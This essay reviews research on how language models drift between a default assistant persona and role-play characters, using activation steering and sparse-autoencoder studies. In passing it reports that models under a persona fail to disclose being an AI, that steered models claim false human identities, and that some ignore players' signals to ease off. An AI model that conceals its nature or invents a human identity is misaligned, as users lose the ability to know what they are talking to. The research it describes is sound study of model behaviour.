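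A difference like this exists for any two groups of replies, so Lu and colleagues checked whether it mattered. They used principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three models, the direction of greatest variation had bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end and consultants, reviewers and evaluators at the other, and it closely matched the Assistant Axis. On a scale where 0 and 1 mark the most extreme roles, the default assistant was 0.03 from the nearer end of this direction and between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end of the next nine. Of these ten directions, the assistant was extreme only on the one along which characters differ most.

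Moving a model along the axis also changes its behaviour. Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles near the assistant's end and asked the models who they were. When they told Qwen to be an economist and asked where it came from, its answer was that Alibaba had developed it in China. As a debugger, it gave its name as Qwen. The researchers then steered the model away from the assistant by changing its activations. The economist now claimed to be from São Paulo, and the debugger claimed to be Alex Carter, with over a decade of experience. With stronger steering, the debugger called itself C-17 and prayed "to the god of the code".

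The unsteered answers are identity breaks that occur in the first reply, without a long chat beforehand. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) reports that models given a professional persona still mentioned being an AI in 36.2% of replies to questions about their expertise, compared with at least 99.8% without a persona. Some models disclosed this 55 to 69 percentage points more often as a financial adviser than as a neurosurgeon. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure By Design*, also found that role-play greatly reduces how often models admit to being an AI when a user asks directly. They consider this a fault because people should be able to find out what they are talking to.

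So a user's experience depends partly on which characters they choose. Reverting to the assistant changes an economist or a patient librarian less than it changes a pirate, because the first two are already close to the assistant. Two people using the same model could honestly disagree about whether it keeps breaking character.

### What base models already contain

Lu and colleagues also tested how much of the axis comes from post-training. They took the axis from the instruct versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions as they completed openings such as "My job is to". When steered towards the assistant, the base models wrote more about being therapists and consultants and less about religious callings. In Gemma, the main directions of variation among roles were nearly identical before and after post-training.

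A base model therefore already has a helpful professional among the characters it learned from human writing. Post-training seems to make that character the default and add the belief that it is an AI. This weakens DarwinAnim8or's idea of the base model as unshaped clay. Starting from a base model should get rid of "As an AI", but a character with a thin card could still turn into a counsellor.

### Why the assistant drifts away too

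Lu and colleagues then found that models can also drift away from the assistant, which looks like the opposite of what users report. They gave the three models no system prompt and had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed in the assistant's range when helping with coding and writing, but drifted far towards the other end of the axis in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI.

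The models' different starting points explain part of the conflict between these findings. A model playing Gaston starts far from the assistant persona, so it has plenty of room to move towards it. A model with no assigned persona starts close to the assistant and can move almost only away from it. Researchers still need to explain why some conversations move a model towards the assistant and others move it away.

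Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages for each model into vectors that capture their meaning, and used these to predict where the reply that followed each one would fall on the axis. The messages accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

These figures fit together better than they seem to. Here is an invented chat with Sir Hugh, on a scale where 0 is a bard and 10 is the assistant:

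| The traveller's message | Position of the reply | Change from the previous reply |
|---|---|---|
| "Whose banner is that?" | 2 | |
| "Who taught you to ride?" | 2 | 0 |
| "How do I treat a lame horse?" | 7 | +5 |
| "And what killed your brother?" | 2 | −5 |

The kind of message determines the position completely. It doesn't determine the change, because a question about the past leaves Sir Hugh where he was in the second row and moves him five places in the fourth. If each reply simply went where the latest message sent it, messages would predict position well and change badly, which is what Lu and colleagues found. (A small drift of the same size on every turn would escape this test, because the regression would treat it as a constant.)

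Requests for practical instructions, technical explanations and edits kept models close to the assistant persona. Messages that asked for a particular author's voice, pressed the model about its own nature or disclosed strong feelings moved models away from it. In one conversation, Lu and colleagues had Qwen play a crooked information broker. Questions about the broker's background moved Qwen away from the assistant persona, and requests for explanations moved it back. After enough explanations, Qwen was in the assistant's normal range, and it refused the next shady request in half of the reruns, though it had gone along with the earlier ones.

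The task conversations in *Persistent Personas?* consist largely of such requests, which would help explain why the Gaston persona faded faster in them. But the latest message can't be the whole explanation. Luz de Araujo and colleagues shuffled their questions, so a message in round 90 was no more task-like, on average, than one in round 5. They also asked identical test questions at each cut, and the answers still got worse at later cuts. The conversation history must also contribute, whether through the model's earlier leaks or the prompt's weakening influence.

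### What this implies for role-play

Most role-play messages are of the kinds that move a model away from the assistant, because they ask it to write in a voice and many are emotional. Role-players should therefore see less leakage than the task conversations produced, and experienced ones also delete leaks as they go. The exceptions are scenes in which the user wants something from the character. That is why Sir Hugh's invented lapse follows the question "Should we ford the river before dark?", which asks for practical advice even though the scene is set in the fourteenth century. A role-player who notices a character turning into an adviser could check what the last message asked for.

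Moving away from the assistant doesn't necessarily bring the model closer to the character. When Lu and colleagues steered hard in that direction, Llama and Gemma became mystical and theatrical whatever role they had. *PersonaArena* (2026) describes a similar fault in simulated role-play, where a character who should have been practical had become over-poetic by the tenth round. Character.AI users made a similar complaint about Pipsqueak 2. Stock prose, such as "a shiver down the spine", may lie at the far end of the axis from the assistant, which would explain why users complain of blandness and melodrama in the same week. This is only a guess, because nobody has measured where such phrases fall on the axis.

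Models keep to the assistant persona less reliably during coding than the 15-turn conversations suggest. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied a real programming session at 12 points and asked each copy an unrelated personal question, such as its favourite programming language. A model typically said it had no preferences when the question followed meaningless filler of the same length, but after the real session it might choose Python. Of 23 models, 17 lost at least 0.3 points on a scale of assistant-like manner from 0 to 3. The change often appeared at the first point measured and then persisted. One short reminder reversed it in nearly all the models tested, though an irrelevant interruption seemed to have some of the same effect.

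Here, the persona that fades is the assistant. Working sessions from other projects had a similar effect, so the cause wasn't specific to one conversation. If a long history weakens whichever persona the model began with, some of what happened to Gaston would happen to any character. But that weakening doesn't explain why his answers picked up "As an AI" in particular, which requires the model to have a default to fall back on.

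### Experiments on role-play itself

A few experiments from 2025 and 2026 had models play characters, often villains, in scenes or something close to them. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that models play characters less faithfully the less moral the characters are, and attributes this to safety training. This fits the report from the Character.AI user whose villains "suddenly have morals", except that a villain softened by safety training would be soft from his first reply.

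In *RoleFUZZER*, Ghate, Saxon and colleagues (2026) tested a menacing game character in eight-turn chats with simulated players. The character was instructed to stay in role, remain menacing and respect any signal that the player wanted to ease off. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to fail by breaking character. The two open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B, stayed in role but ignored the player's signals, which was also a failure. If role-players call the open models better at staying in character, they may partly be noticing this behavior. The method searches for situations that make a model fail, so it doesn't show how often Haiku would break character with an ordinary player.

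Companies treat broken character as a measurable defect. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer MiniMax, describes a role-play test that deducts points for breaking character and for errors of logic. According to the report, the scores correlate strongly with how much people use the product. This suggests that users mind these faults, but it doesn't show which of the two they mind more.

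*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of how a model plays a character. It compares a small Gemma 3 model answering as the assistant, playing one of four characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy), and writing a story. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features, many of which correspond to something recognisable. They strengthened or suppressed features to see what each one did.

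Some features made the model stop playing the character and comment on how it would play one. Others kept the character's identity but added the assistant's habits, such as offering help or asking if there were more questions. These effects almost exactly match identity breaks and register leaks, and in this model they have separate internal sources. That would explain why a model trained never to mention being an AI can still sound like one.

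The features for the assistant's habits were active in 82% of the assistant's replies on average, 57% of the characters' replies and at most about 2% of stories. One feature, which makes the model validate the user's feelings, was active in at least 99.5% of replies from every character, including Poppy, a dog. When a user mentions a partner's good luck with an airline and a broken suitcase, Poppy barks, calls it the best news ever and starts to explain that "as a dog" she understands frustration.

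Danilov and colleagues conclude that a role-play character is built on top of the assistant, while a character in a story is not. This conclusion calls for some caution because nearly all the messages to the characters expressed an emotion, which most people would respond to with sympathy, and the stories had no user to sympathise with. Sympathy less easily explains the results for another feature, which represents being Gemma, Google's language model. That feature was active in 11% to 68% of the characters' replies, depending on the character, but hardly ever in stories. Poppy didn't say she was Gemma, but in Fraile Navarro's terms, the model was enacting a dog while it still represented the assistant.

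The researchers also found features that activate when the model is immersed in a role. One was active in 4% of the assistant's replies, 45% of the teacher's, and nearly all of the janitor's, robot's and dog's. The teacher was also the character most like the assistant. Suppressing this feature brought back the assistant's manner. Strong emotion from the user could activate it even without role-play. In a small test of ten-turn conversations, an emotional user pushed Gemma into this state immediately, while a Llama model took about four turns to reach its usual role-play level. Neutral conversations shifted neither model. This agrees with what Lu and colleagues saw in therapy-like conversations, and suggests that emotional scenes may help a model stay in character.

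The models tested were small, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the main experiment looked at replies of only 50 tokens, so it can't show what happens to Poppy after a hundred rounds. The prompts for characters began "You are", while the prompts for stories asked the model to write one. SillyTavern's default instruction, to write the character's next reply in a fictional chat, falls between the two. If that instruction makes the model work as it does when writing a story, the assistant's habits should mostly disappear from Sir Hugh's replies. Anyone with the same tools could easily test this.
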